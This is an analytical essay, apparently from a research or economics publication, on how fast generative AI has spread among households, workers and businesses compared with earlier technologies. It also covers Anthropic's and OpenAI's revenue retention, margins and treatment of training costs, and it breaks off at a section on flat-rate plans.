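Electricity took about four decades to spread from almost no American households to 70% of them, and the telephone took about six. Epoch AI analysed a chart of adoption histories compiled by Nicholas Felton and Karl Hartig and found that later technologies generally spread faster. On the fitted trend, the time to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Extending the trend to 2022 gives about 8 years to reach 10% of households, 12 to reach half and 13 to reach 70%. Generative AI use passed half of American adults in the second quarter of 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

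In the historical data, adoption sped up only in its later stages. The time a new technology took to reach its first 10% of households did not fall during the century. Better roads, wiring and shops evidently helped established products reach everyone else sooner, but new products still took years to reach their first customers. AI's quick start is therefore more unusual than its later growth.

The comparison is biased against AI because it counts individual users of AI but whole households for earlier technologies, and a household counts as an adopter if anyone in it has the technology. If 45% of individuals use AI and partners decide independently, about 70% of two-adult households contain a user. Partners tend to be alike, so the real figure would be between 45% and 70%. The trend is also biased, because Epoch AI fitted it only to technologies that eventually reached 70% of households.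 It therefore describes how quickly successful products spread, and a forecaster who applies it to AI assumes that AI will be one of them.

Owning one of these older technologies also suggested regular use, because a family would rarely wire its house or buy a refrigerator just to use the technology once a month.

### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

Economists who compare countries separate adoption lag from depth of use, which a single adoption rate combines. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a country. The depth of use is how much of the technology the country eventually uses for its size. If one country gets its first tractors in 1920 and another in 1950, but both end up with a tractor on every farm, they differ only in lag. If a third country also gets its first tractors in 1920 but ends up with one for every ten farms,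 it differs from the first only in depth.

Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They inferred the lags from the shape of each growth curve. Growth is steep just after a technology arrives and then slows, so a steep curve indicates a late arrival, while shallow use lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The average lag was 45 years. Newer inventions had shorter lags, ranging from over a century for steamships and motor ships to less than a decade for the internet. Comin and Hobijn calculated that differences in the timing of adoption explain at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries.

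A later paper by Comin and Mestieri (2018), *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that the lag between rich and poor countries in adopting new technologies had shrunk, but the gap in how intensively they used them had grown. In the twentieth century, differences in use did more than differences in timing to widen the income gap, so faster arrival was not enough for poor countries to catch up.

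ChatGPT became available in most countries on the day of its release, so its adoption lag there was almost zero. But use of generative AI still varies widely. Microsoft estimates that in the second half of 2025, 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used it, compared with under 10% in some poorer countries. Use tends to rise with national income. If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, who benefits will depend mostly on how much people use it rather than how early it arrived.

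### Trying a cheap tool

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied a similar distinction to Bick and colleagues' results in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate adoption, a person's decision to use a tool, from diffusion, the slower process in which organisations and industries change how they work. For example, factory owners bought electric motors long before they gained much from them, because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around the motors.

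Narayanan and Kapoor point out that although 40% of adults used AI in August 2024, it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They argue that counting someone who tries a free chatbot the same as someone who buys an expensive computer makes AI adoption look faster by comparison. Measured by intensity of use, AI may have spread much more slowly than the computer did.

In the revised working paper, AI assisted an estimated 1.3–5.4% of all working hours. This is the share of workers who had used AI in the previous week (21.8%) multiplied by the share of their hours that AI assisted (6.0–24.9%). The range is wide because people chose from broad answers, such as "15 to 59 minutes" a day. In the journal version, the estimate is 1–7%.

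No equivalent figure exists for the computer because CPS interviewers in 1984 didn't ask about hours, so it's unknown which technology was used more intensively. With 25% of workers using computers, their use would have matched AI's upper estimate of 7% of working time if users averaged 28% of the working day, or about two and a quarter hours, at the machine. Many early users were secretaries, clerks and programmers, so they may well have spent longer. If so, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the computer was ahead by this measure, although AI fairly clearly had more users. If computer users averaged less than 20 minutes a day, AI was ahead even on its lowest estimate.

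A reply to Narayanan and Kapoor has to show that people are using AI more intensively, and the surveys support this only in part. The number of frequent users has risen quickly, but mostly because more people use AI, and the typical user's habits have changed little. In Gallup's polls, the share of employees who use AI at least a few times a week rose from 11% in 2023 to 19% in mid-2025 and 28% in February 2026. The share who use it at all grew almost as fast, so frequent users went from 52% of all users to 56% over the whole period. In Bick and colleagues' data, daily users made up 29% of everyone who used AI at work both in November 2024 and a year later.

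People may be using chatbots more heavily without using them more often, for example by giving them longer and harder jobs. Sam Altman said in October 2024 that OpenAI was processing 50 times as many tokens as eleven months earlier, while Epoch AI estimates that the number of OpenAI users had grown by a factor of 2.5 to 3. That implies up to 20 times as many tokens per user, though longer answers and automated requests from businesses could account for much of the increase. The FRED Blog, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that the share of working hours assisted by AI has risen steadily since 2024, as has the time workers say they save.

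In four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (*What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, 2026) showed each worker the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. Adoption was above 20% in four in five occupations, but above 70% in only one in six. No single task reached 70%. The researchers describe this as "widespread but shallow", which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

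Bick and colleagues are more optimistic about what comes next. People with more experience of AI used it for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs included a task well suited to AI were also more likely to use it for their other tasks. Bick and colleagues suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, which people make for one obvious purpose before they find others. If so, today's shallow use is an early stage of deeper use. Enthusiasm could explain some of the same pattern, since keen people start earlier and try more things. To address this, they used differences in workplace adoption that probably didn't depend on a person's own enthusiasm, and found that these predicted use at home too. This supports the learning explanation but doesn't show how much deeper use will become.

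Hours of use may also become a worse measure of depth as AI agents improve. A programmer who spends two minutes describing a job to a coding agent would report two minutes of AI use, even if the agent then worked for an hour.

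## How many businesses use AI, and how deeply

In the autumn of 2026, about a quarter of American businesses told the US Census Bureau that they used AI. More than half of the businesses on one payments platform were paying for it. Earlier in the year, nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations used it regularly. These figures are based on different groups of firms and different definitions of use.

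### Who does the counting

The Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year and contacts a sixth of them every two weeks, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). Most private employers outside farming are eligible. Answering is voluntary, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 10%, or some 117,000 businesses, responded to a special round of AI questions last winter. The Bureau weights the answers to correct for differences in response by state, industry and size, but owners who reply may still differ from similar owners who don't. It estimated that 25.0% of businesses used AI in the two weeks to November 1, 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the series by the consultancy Kent Applied.

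Ramp sells corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it can see what its customers buy. It counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. In September 2026, 55.9% of the more than 85,000 businesses in its sample were adopters, up 12.1 percentage points in a year. Payment records don't depend on how a manager understands a survey question, but they miss free accounts and accounts that employees pay for themselves. They also cover only Ramp's customers, but FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presented the September figure as the share of "all businesses".

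The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and 89% said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, such as marketing or finance (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of world GDP, so the result is not a count of firms, as Benaich (2026) also points out in *AI adoption in 2026*.

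Other researchers ask executives about their own firms. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked 1,032 American executives whether their firms used any of seven kinds of AI. The bank estimated that 78% of employees worked at firms that did, according to Allen. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

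Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, coordinates an official survey in 32 countries. It measures the use of eight AI technologies among firms with at least ten employees, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The share of EU firms using at least one of them rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. Denmark had the highest rate that year, at 42%.

| Group | Rate | Date | What counts as use |
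|---|---|---|---|
| American businesses with employees | 25.0% | Two weeks to November 1, 2026 | AI in any business function during those weeks |
| EU businesses with at least ten employees | 20% | 2025 | Any of eight AI technologies |
| Ramp's customers | 55.9% | September 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month |
| American executives' firms, weighted by employment | 78% | November 2025 | Any of seven kinds of AI |
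| McKinsey's respondents, worldwide | 89% | May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function |

### The same economy at 20% and 60%

Most firms are small, but most employees work for large ones, so an adoption rate depends heavily on whether each firm counts equally or in proportion to its staff. Suppose an economy has 950 firms with six employees each and 50 firms with 300 each. If only the larger firms use AI, the adoption rate is 5% when firms count equally and about 72% when they are weighted by staff.

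| | Firms | Employees | Firms using AI | Employees at firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms | 950 | 5,700 | 162 | 972 |
| Large firms | 50 | 15,000 | 38 | 11,400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20,700 | 200 (20%) | 12,372 (60%) |

Twenty percent of firms use AI, and they employ 60% of workers. If the remaining 12 large firms also start using AI, the share of workers employed at firms that use it rises to 77%, but the share of firms using it rises only to 21%. Neither figure measures how many workers use AI. If one in three employees uses it at the firms that already use AI, only 20% of all workers do.

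The example is close to the real distribution of American firms. Allen reports that those with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of the total but provide only 27% of the jobs. *AI Adoption in America* (McElheran, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that fewer than 6% of the 850,000 firms in a 2018 survey used AI, but that these firms employed just over 18% of workers. By last winter, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of firms used AI and they employed 32% of workers, a proportionally smaller gap. The two surveys define AI differently, but the change suggests that small firms have been catching up.

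Allen thought differences in sampling and weighting were probably the main reason the surveys disagreed. A later Census figure, weighted by employment, suggests that weighting explains less of the gap than Allen thought. Weighting by employment raises the Census estimate by 14 points, while the Atlanta Fed's estimate is 60 points above the original 18%.

### Lists, receipts and hidden use

Differences in how the surveys ask about AI probably explain much of the remaining gap. The Atlanta Fed's list included robotics and data processing with machine learning. An executive may tick one of these without thinking of the firm as an AI user, and might answer no to the Census Bureau's more general question. When the Atlanta Fed counted only text generation with large language models, its employment-weighted estimate fell from 78% to 54%. Managers may also now exaggerate AI use, as Allen suspects,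 which would raise the estimate.

Managers may also not know whether their staff use AI. In the Census Bureau's winter survey, workers used AI for their tasks at 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. At least 5% of firms therefore had staff who used AI without the firm formally adopting it. Weighted by employment, the difference was nine points. In the regular survey in late 2025, 10–11% of respondents said they didn't know whether their business used AI. Hidden use is common enough to matter to employers, but not to explain a 60-point gap.

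Ramp's rate also seems to be higher because its customers are more eager to buy software than similar firms elsewhere. The mix of industries and sizes can't account for the gap, which also appears among retailers and among small businesses. Ramp's rate for retailers was 49.9% in September, whereas the Census Bureau had found about 14% in May. Half of the small businesses on Ramp paid for AI, more than twice the share of small businesses in the Census survey that said they used it. Ramp's estimate should be lower than the Census Bureau's if the two covered similar firms, because Ramp misses free accounts.

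At last year's pace, AI adoption among Ramp's own customers would take more than three and a half more years to reach 100%, even if it didn't slow as it got close. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* nevertheless said business adoption was "rapidly approaching 100%", and gave that as the reason the company would focus on spending per employee.

### A Census question that changed twice

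From September 2023, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI in "producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, an American think tank. In November 2025 the Bureau asked instead about use in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3%.

Most of this jump came from the change in wording. Under the old question, the rate had risen 3.9 points in a year, or about a third of a point a month. A government shutdown stopped data collection for six weeks just before the change, so the last result from the old question and the first from the new one were roughly two months apart. At the earlier pace, adoption would have grown by about 0.7 points over those two months, so the new question accounts for more than 6 of the 7.3 points.

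European data show why the wording made such a difference. According to the St. Louis Fed, only 21% of EU firms that use AI apply it to production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales and 31% for organising business processes. That makes using AI for any purpose about five times as common as using it in production. On that basis, the St. Louis Fed's economists projected that 34% of American firms would report using AI if asked a broad question. The new Census question produced half that figure, perhaps because it offers a few examples instead of a list of technologies to tick.

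The Bureau's change covered more uses of AI but broke continuity with its earlier data. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supported the change because AI in accounting or hiring can matter as much as AI in production. But it quoted a Census economist's concern that the Bureau would have to start again and could no longer track growth since 2023.

Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% used AI in September 2025, about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The survey question changed between the first two dates, so the apparent surge between them isn't real, and only the rise from 30% to 40.7% is a like-for-like comparison. Short-term falls have also misled readers. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo published a chart suggesting that adoption was falling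 at large companies, but their rate rose steadily under the new wording.

Since the rewording, the overall adoption rate has risen from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Growth sped up, with a gain of 2.2 points by early May and 5.1 points over the next five months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that at first only firms with at least 20 employees showed a significant increase. By October, even the smallest groups of firms had reached 21–23%.

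The Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because of an executive order. The new question explains that the term formerly meant AI and gives different examples. The next two estimates were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change has had no obvious effect yet, though only two of the six panels had seen the new wording by then.

### From a licence to redesigned work

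A firm that uses AI may have bought a few licences, run a pilot, made AI part of its employees' regular work, or reorganised that work. Ramp's figures measure the purchase of a licence, which can be a small step. The median firm that paid for AI in September spent $15.70 per employee that month. If an account cost $30 a month, this would cover about half the staff.

McKinsey's survey has the clearest evidence on pilots. Among respondents whose organisations used AI, 22% said they were still experimenting, 34% were running pilots and 44% had begun to scale AI across the organisation, or about 20%, 30% and 39% of all respondents. A year earlier, 38% of users had started scaling, but only 7% said they had fully scaled AI, according to IDM's *McKinsey*. The share of organisations using AI at all rose only from 88% to 89%, so almost all of the recent change was in how deeply organisations used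 AI.

Regular use by staff is less common among ordinary businesses. Last winter, workers used AI at 23% of American firms, and 65% of those firms used it for three tasks or fewer. Writing and editing was by far the most common task. Of the firms that used AI in a business function, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, so about 8% of all American firms used it in four or more. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week.

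In McKinsey's survey, about 28% of organisations using AI, or a quarter of all respondents, said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of it. The share was nearly three quarters in the small group that reported the largest financial gains, and a quarter among other users. These figures depend on what managers consider "fundamental", and the sample includes many large companies.

The Census results suggest a much lower rate across the economy. Two thirds of firms using AI said that it only helped workers with tasks, without replacing tasks or creating new ones. At most 8% of all firms could therefore have used AI to replace or create tasks. Payment data also show little sign of firms handing work over completely. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that businesses' token use falls sharply at weekends, much like their card spending, and that weekend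 use isn't rising over time. Agents working around the clock without direction would use tokens more evenly across the week. An employee could still start an agent on Tuesday and leave it to work for hours, so the data are better evidence that people set the schedule than of how much work the agents do.

| Stage | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for AI | 55.9% | Ramp's customers, September 2026 |
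| Running pilots, but not yet scaling | about 30% | McKinsey's respondents, 2026 |
| Scaling AI across the organisation | about 39% | McKinsey's respondents, 2026 |
| Workers use AI for tasks | 23% | American businesses, winter 2025–26 |
| Fundamentally redesigned workflows | about 25% | McKinsey's respondents, 2026 |

These percentages can't trace how many firms move from one stage to the next, because they come from different groups.

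### Cloud computing, online sales and electric motors

Cloud computing is the closest comparison, because Eurostat measures it in the same survey and for the same sizes of firm. About 19% of EU firms bought cloud services in 2014, eight years after Amazon launched its main cloud business, and about 41% did in 2021. AI reached 20% less than three years after ChatGPT's release, although about 8% of EU firms already used some form of AI before then. Eurostat has no comparable cloud figures from before 2014, so the survey can't show which technology spread faster up to about 20%. It is also too early to compare their growth beyond that level.

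Online selling spread more slowly and may never reach as large a share of firms. The share of EU firms that sold online rose from about 17% to 23% in the decade to 2022. Many builders and dentists have little to sell online. Yet e-commerce transformed retailing, so a technology can have large effects even if most firms don't use it.

Historical figures for electric motors usually measure their share of factory power rather than the share of firms using them. Motors provided about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than half by 1919. A large factory counts for more than a workshop in these figures, so they can't be compared with the share of businesses using AI. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of working hours it assists, which Bick and colleagues estimated at 1–7% in late 2024. By that measure, AI was at roughly the stage electric motors had reached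 around 1900.

### Large bills at a few firms

The share of American businesses using AI rose by about a third between late December 2025 and late September 2026, from 17.7% to 23.8%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate roughly quadrupled over the same nine months, from $30 billion to $121 billion. Consumers and foreign customers contributed to that growth, but revenue grew so much faster than adoption that businesses already using AI probably also spent much more.

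In September, the median firm in the top 1% of AI buyers in Ramp's records spent $9,568 per employee, about 600 times as much as the median buyer. Over a year, that would be about $115,000 per employee, as much as many salaries. The median firm in the top 10% spent $813 per employee a month.

A rough estimate from these figures is that the top 1% of buyers account for about half of all spending and the top 10% for nearly 90%. This assumes that every buyer has the same number of employees and that spending per employee follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits Ramp's three medians fairly well. If the heaviest spenders per employee are mostly small software companies, their true share is lower. Even so, AI revenue probably depends more on a few firms' budgets than on thousands of new buyers.

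Spending also grew faster than the number of buyers in September. The adoption rate on Ramp rose by 0.6 points, while spending per employee rose 7% at the median buyer and 12% in the top 1%. Growth was weaker the following month, when total AI spending on Ramp rose by 1.65% (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). In a mid-2026 survey of executives in seven countries, only a net 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If they are right, most further growth at these firms will have to come from heavier use.

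The heaviest users of AI are in a few industries. In May 2026, the Census Bureau found that 39.7% of information businesses, which include software publishers, and 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with 19.8% of all businesses. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the rate had already reached 50–60% last winter. These figures measure how many businesses use AI rather than how much they spend on it, but large firms in these industries have many employees who could use AI for much of their work.

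Using AI for software development is especially expensive because a coding agent may read thousands of lines of code, write a change, test it and try again, consuming tokens at every step. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that businesses spent $7.3 billion in 2025 on AI tools for particular departments, including $4.0 billion on coding tools. The $4.0 billion is 11% of Menlo's $37 billion total for generative AI. Coding's full share is probably higher, because the total also includes payments for models that firms use partly for programming, but Menlo's figures don't show how much higher.

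In McKinsey's survey, about two in ten respondents said their organisations were scaling up their use of coding agents. The share was 31% at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue. Among respondents at organisations using AI, 32% said they had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. Among the organisations reporting the largest financial gains from AI, 18% had restricted their use of coding agents because of the expense, about three times the share among other organisations.

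## Whether customers stay and whether sales cover costs

If a few heavy spenders supply most AI revenue, its future depends on whether they stay and pay more than it costs to serve them. Anthropic's September 2025 customers were paying about nine times as much a year later, though that average doesn't show how many had left. Anthropic came close to breaking even in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI spent more than $2 for every dollar of sales.

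### Retention by cohort

A cohort is a group of customers who joined in the same period. A software company might sign up three cohorts in a year and later count how many customers in each are still paying.

| Joined | Customers at first | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 70 | 62 | 60 |
| April | 200 | 150 | 138 | – |
| July | 400 | 320 | – | – |

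Each row shows how quickly one cohort's customers leave. The January cohort lost 30 customers in its first three months but only two in its last three, so most of the remaining customers will probably stay. Each column compares cohorts at the same age. After three months the company had kept 70% of the January cohort, 75% of April's and 80% of July's, so newer customers are staying longer. By October the company had 518 customers, about five times as many as in January, although 182 of the 700 who had joined had left.

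The table counts customers, not money. Net revenue retention measures money:

net revenue retention = what last year's customers pay now / what they paid a year ago

Suppose 100 customers pay $1 each. Over the next year 40 leave, and the other 60 raise their spending to $15 each. Revenue from the original group has risen from $100 to $900, so net revenue retention is 900%, even though 40% of the customers have left. It would also be 900% if all 100 had stayed and paid $9 each, or if 99 had left and the remaining one paid $900.

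Gross revenue retention distinguishes these cases because it counts each customer's payment only up to what that customer paid last year. It is 60% in the first case, 100% in the second and 1% in the third.

### Anthropic's 900%

Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% as of September 30, 2026, in both its original IPO filing and the November amendment, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In June, before the filing, PitchBook had conservatively estimated 140%, with an upper bound of 170%.

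The highest figure a listed software company had previously reported was 189%, from the data company Snowflake in late 2019, according to *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?* (Armstrong, 2026). The median for such companies is 110%. Armstrong warns that the definitions differ. Anthropic counts only "qualified customers" and excludes individuals on its Pro and Max plans, who may cancel more readily than businesses.

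Customers that Anthropic already had a year earlier probably accounted for most of its growth. Its quarterly revenue rose 12.3-fold in the year to the third quarter, from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion. If the 900% figure applied to all revenue, those customers would have supplied about $12.4 billion of the latest quarter's sales and new customers about $4.5 billion. The true split is different because the figure excludes subscribers.

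That also suggests that many of the 11,900 customers now paying at least $100,000 a year, up from about 950, were small customers before. A customer that had been paying a little over $11,000 a year would have reached $100,000 with ninefold growth.

More than 1,900 customers paid over $1 million, and about 250 of those paid over $10 million. The 11,900 larger customers paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of the past year's revenue, according to Sacra, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers accounted for the rest, at roughly $230 each.

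The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $8.3 billion. They averaged $1.7 billion each, and none exceeded 10% of the total. Their share seems to be falling. They supplied 21% of third-quarter revenue, which implies about 29% in the first half of the year if the same five companies led throughout.

Net revenue retention will almost certainly fall. For any group of customers, it can't exceed the growth in the group's total revenue, which also includes sales to new customers. If Anthropic's sales grow 5% a month over the next year, they will reach 1.8 times their current level, so retention across the whole business can be at most 180%. That would still be excellent for a software company, but only a fifth of the latest figure.

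### Switching without leaving

A business can move most of its work to a rival and still count as a customer. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a given task best. It cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Such a move would lower gross revenue retention, but growth in one large customer's spending could easily offset it in net revenue retention.

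Customers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The coding application Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor can use its own model for routine requests and still sell Claude to programmers who ask for it, so Anthropic could lose sales while keeping Cursor as a customer. Fireworks, an American hosting company, offers Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and keeps none of the customer's data, which addresses one common objection to Chinese models.

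Some evidence suggests that customers are becoming more attached to Anthropic. More than half of those paying at least $100,000 now use its developer platform together with at least one of its own applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic客户净收入留存率达到900% 企业客户持续扩大Claude使用规模* (2026). Replacing two products takes more work than replacing one. But this group also grew a great deal over that period, so the increase may only reflect new customers who buy differently from the old ones.

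Few customers have committed to staying. Anthropic's contracts let many of them reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, as Herrera and Kahn (2026) explain in *Anthropic’s S-1 makes clear it’s on the hook for billions in compute*. The company has been offering cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. Revenue under contract but not yet booked rose from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September. The September figure equals only about two months of sales at October's pace.

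Armstrong compares model developers to film studios, whose success depends on their next release, because new models quickly come to account for most of Anthropic's sales. But most of the customers buying the new models were switching from an earlier Anthropic model. Switching to another supplier takes more effort, although some applications can already send requests to several suppliers.

Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown is a test of how readily customers switch providers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes it largely to Anthropic's models, which users liked less than OpenAI's that summer. Consistent with this, OpenAI's revenue grew nearly 50% in the same quarter, helped by new models and steep price cuts. The pattern reversed in the autumn, when OpenAI's sales stalled after a poorly received release and Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in a month.

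But Anthropic's sales also slowed because it cut off some customers who hadn't chosen to leave. It estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms had supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7–2.3 billion. Armstrong reports that most were AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers, and that Anthropic cut them off in August and September.

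Some heavy buyers also spent less on AI overall. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reported that spending among the top 1% of buyers in Ramp's payment records peaked in July, so their 12% increase in September made up only part of the fall after that peak. Switching from Anthropic to OpenAI at the same prices would not have lowered their total spending. Lower prices, summer holidays or tighter budgets could each explain the fall.

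### Lower prices and more use

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue grew 47%, and would have grown about 52% without the price cuts that cost it about $600 million. The cuts had only a modest effect on growth because customers used far more tokens.

For revenue to keep growing, customers must keep running enough extra tasks to more than offset any fall in the price per task. According to Armstrong, Anthropic says each model release cuts the cost of a task by 25–45%. To keep revenue level, customers would have to run 33% more tasks if they paid 25% less per task, and 82% more if they paid 45% less.

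Armstrong sees evidence that cheaper AI increases total spending. After Anthropic cut prices with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, its quarterly revenue growth rose from 48% to 132%. But Opus 4.5 was also a much better coding model than its predecessors, so the price cut may have contributed little. A cleaner test would compare customers' spending before and after a price cut on an otherwise unchanged model.

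Anthropic's customers can cut their spending by switching to one of its smaller models, even if list prices stay the same. A million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5.1, $20 from Opus 5.5 and $10 from Sonnet 5.5. A business that finds Sonnet good enough for work it had been giving to Fable would pay 80% less for the same number of output tokens.

### Consumers who cancel

Neither Anthropic's retention figure nor OpenAI's subscriber totals show how many consumers leave. Anthropic's figure excludes Pro and Max subscribers, and OpenAI's totals only show sign-ups minus cancellations.

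A company can grow quickly even while many of its customers cancel. OpenAI's paying subscribers, including those on business plans, rose from about 59 million in February 2026 to 100 million in early December. If 5% had cancelled each month, a hypothetical rate, about 36 million would have left over nine months, and OpenAI would have needed about 77 million new or returning subscribers to gain 41 million. At that rate, only 54% of the subscribers who joined at the same time would remain after a year.

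A business whose customers often cancel can keep growing while plenty of people haven't tried it. Once most of the likely buyers have tried it, growth depends on winning back people who cancelled, and sales can flatten quickly.

### Profit, loss and "adjusted" margins

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarises documents on OpenAI's results that *The Wall Street Journal* saw. The table is in billions of dollars.

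| | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Operating profit | 1.0 | −0.6 | – | – |
| Adjusted operating profit | 2.2 | 2.5 | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% | −150% | −109% |

Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. In the third quarter these came to about $3.1 billion, the difference between the adjusted profit and the operating loss. A programme that matches employees' donations accounted for $2.0 billion, so most of the remaining $1.1 billion was probably share-based pay.

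Leaving out the donations makes it easier to see how the business itself is doing. There is less reason to leave out share-based pay. It uses no cash, but it gives employees part of the company at the other shareholders' expense, and Anthropic would have to pay higher salaries without it.

The adjusted figure includes computing, which explains why the margin fell. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter. If we assume, purely for illustration, that this was a third more than the price under a long contract, the same capacity would have cost $3.75 billion under such a contract, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $680 million instead of a loss.

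Total spending on computing and infrastructure, including research, rose from about $5.6 billion to $9.9 billion between the two quarters. The $4.3 billion increase equaled 80% of the extra revenue.

About $21.9 billion of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing instruments, mostly because the company's valuation had risen, so most of the loss did not come from running the business. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026.

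OpenAI's adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109% because revenue grew by a larger percentage than adjusted costs did. Its loss still grew, because adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion, from $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, while revenue rose by only $3.3 billion, or about $1.24 of extra cost for each extra dollar of sales.

Companies choose their own definitions of "adjusted", so the two companies' margins may leave out different costs. OpenAI also books some partner sales net, which makes its losses look larger as a percentage of revenue. Neither problem could explain the full 124-point gap. Even if booking those sales gross doubled OpenAI's quarterly revenue, the same loss would give a margin of −55%.

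### Is training a running cost?

Both companies' losses depend partly on how research spending is counted. US accounting rules generally treat it as a cost when it happens, even if the resulting model earns money later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in interviews that this can make a company with profitable models look unprofitable. The following example uses an invented company, with amounts in billions of dollars.

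| Year | Revenue from the current model | Cost of serving it | Training the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 16 | −8 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 16 | +16 |

The first model cost $1 billion to train and brought in $2 billion after serving costs. The second and third also earned back twice their training cost. The company still reported growing losses for three years, because each year it trained a model four times as expensive as the last. It became profitable once training costs stopped rising.

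The argument depends on the next model succeeding. If the third model had brought in only $16 billion, as the second did, it would have earned $8 billion after serving costs, half its training cost. The heavy losses in the annual accounts would then have been an accurate picture of the business, and the earlier models' success would have been a poor guide to how the third would do.

Whether training counts as an investment also depends on how long a model keeps earning money. A factory can do so for decades, but most of Anthropic's sales come from models less than six months old. A developer that stopped training would soon be selling old models at falling prices while competitors sold better ones. For a company that wants to stay at the frontier, training is therefore closer to a running cost, like a newspaper's spending on reporting. It would become more like an investment if progress slowed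 across the industry and customers kept using the same models for years.

Separating the computing used to serve customers from the computing used for research would show what current customers cost. Herrera and Kahn estimate that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens in the first half of 2026, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and $9.7 billion on research computing. But Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent only $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in those months. The research figure may include salaries or other costs, so the split is too uncertain to calculate a precise margin.

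### Flat-rate plans for heavy users

Flat-rate plans can buy revenue growth at a loss, because the price stays the same however much a subscriber uses.

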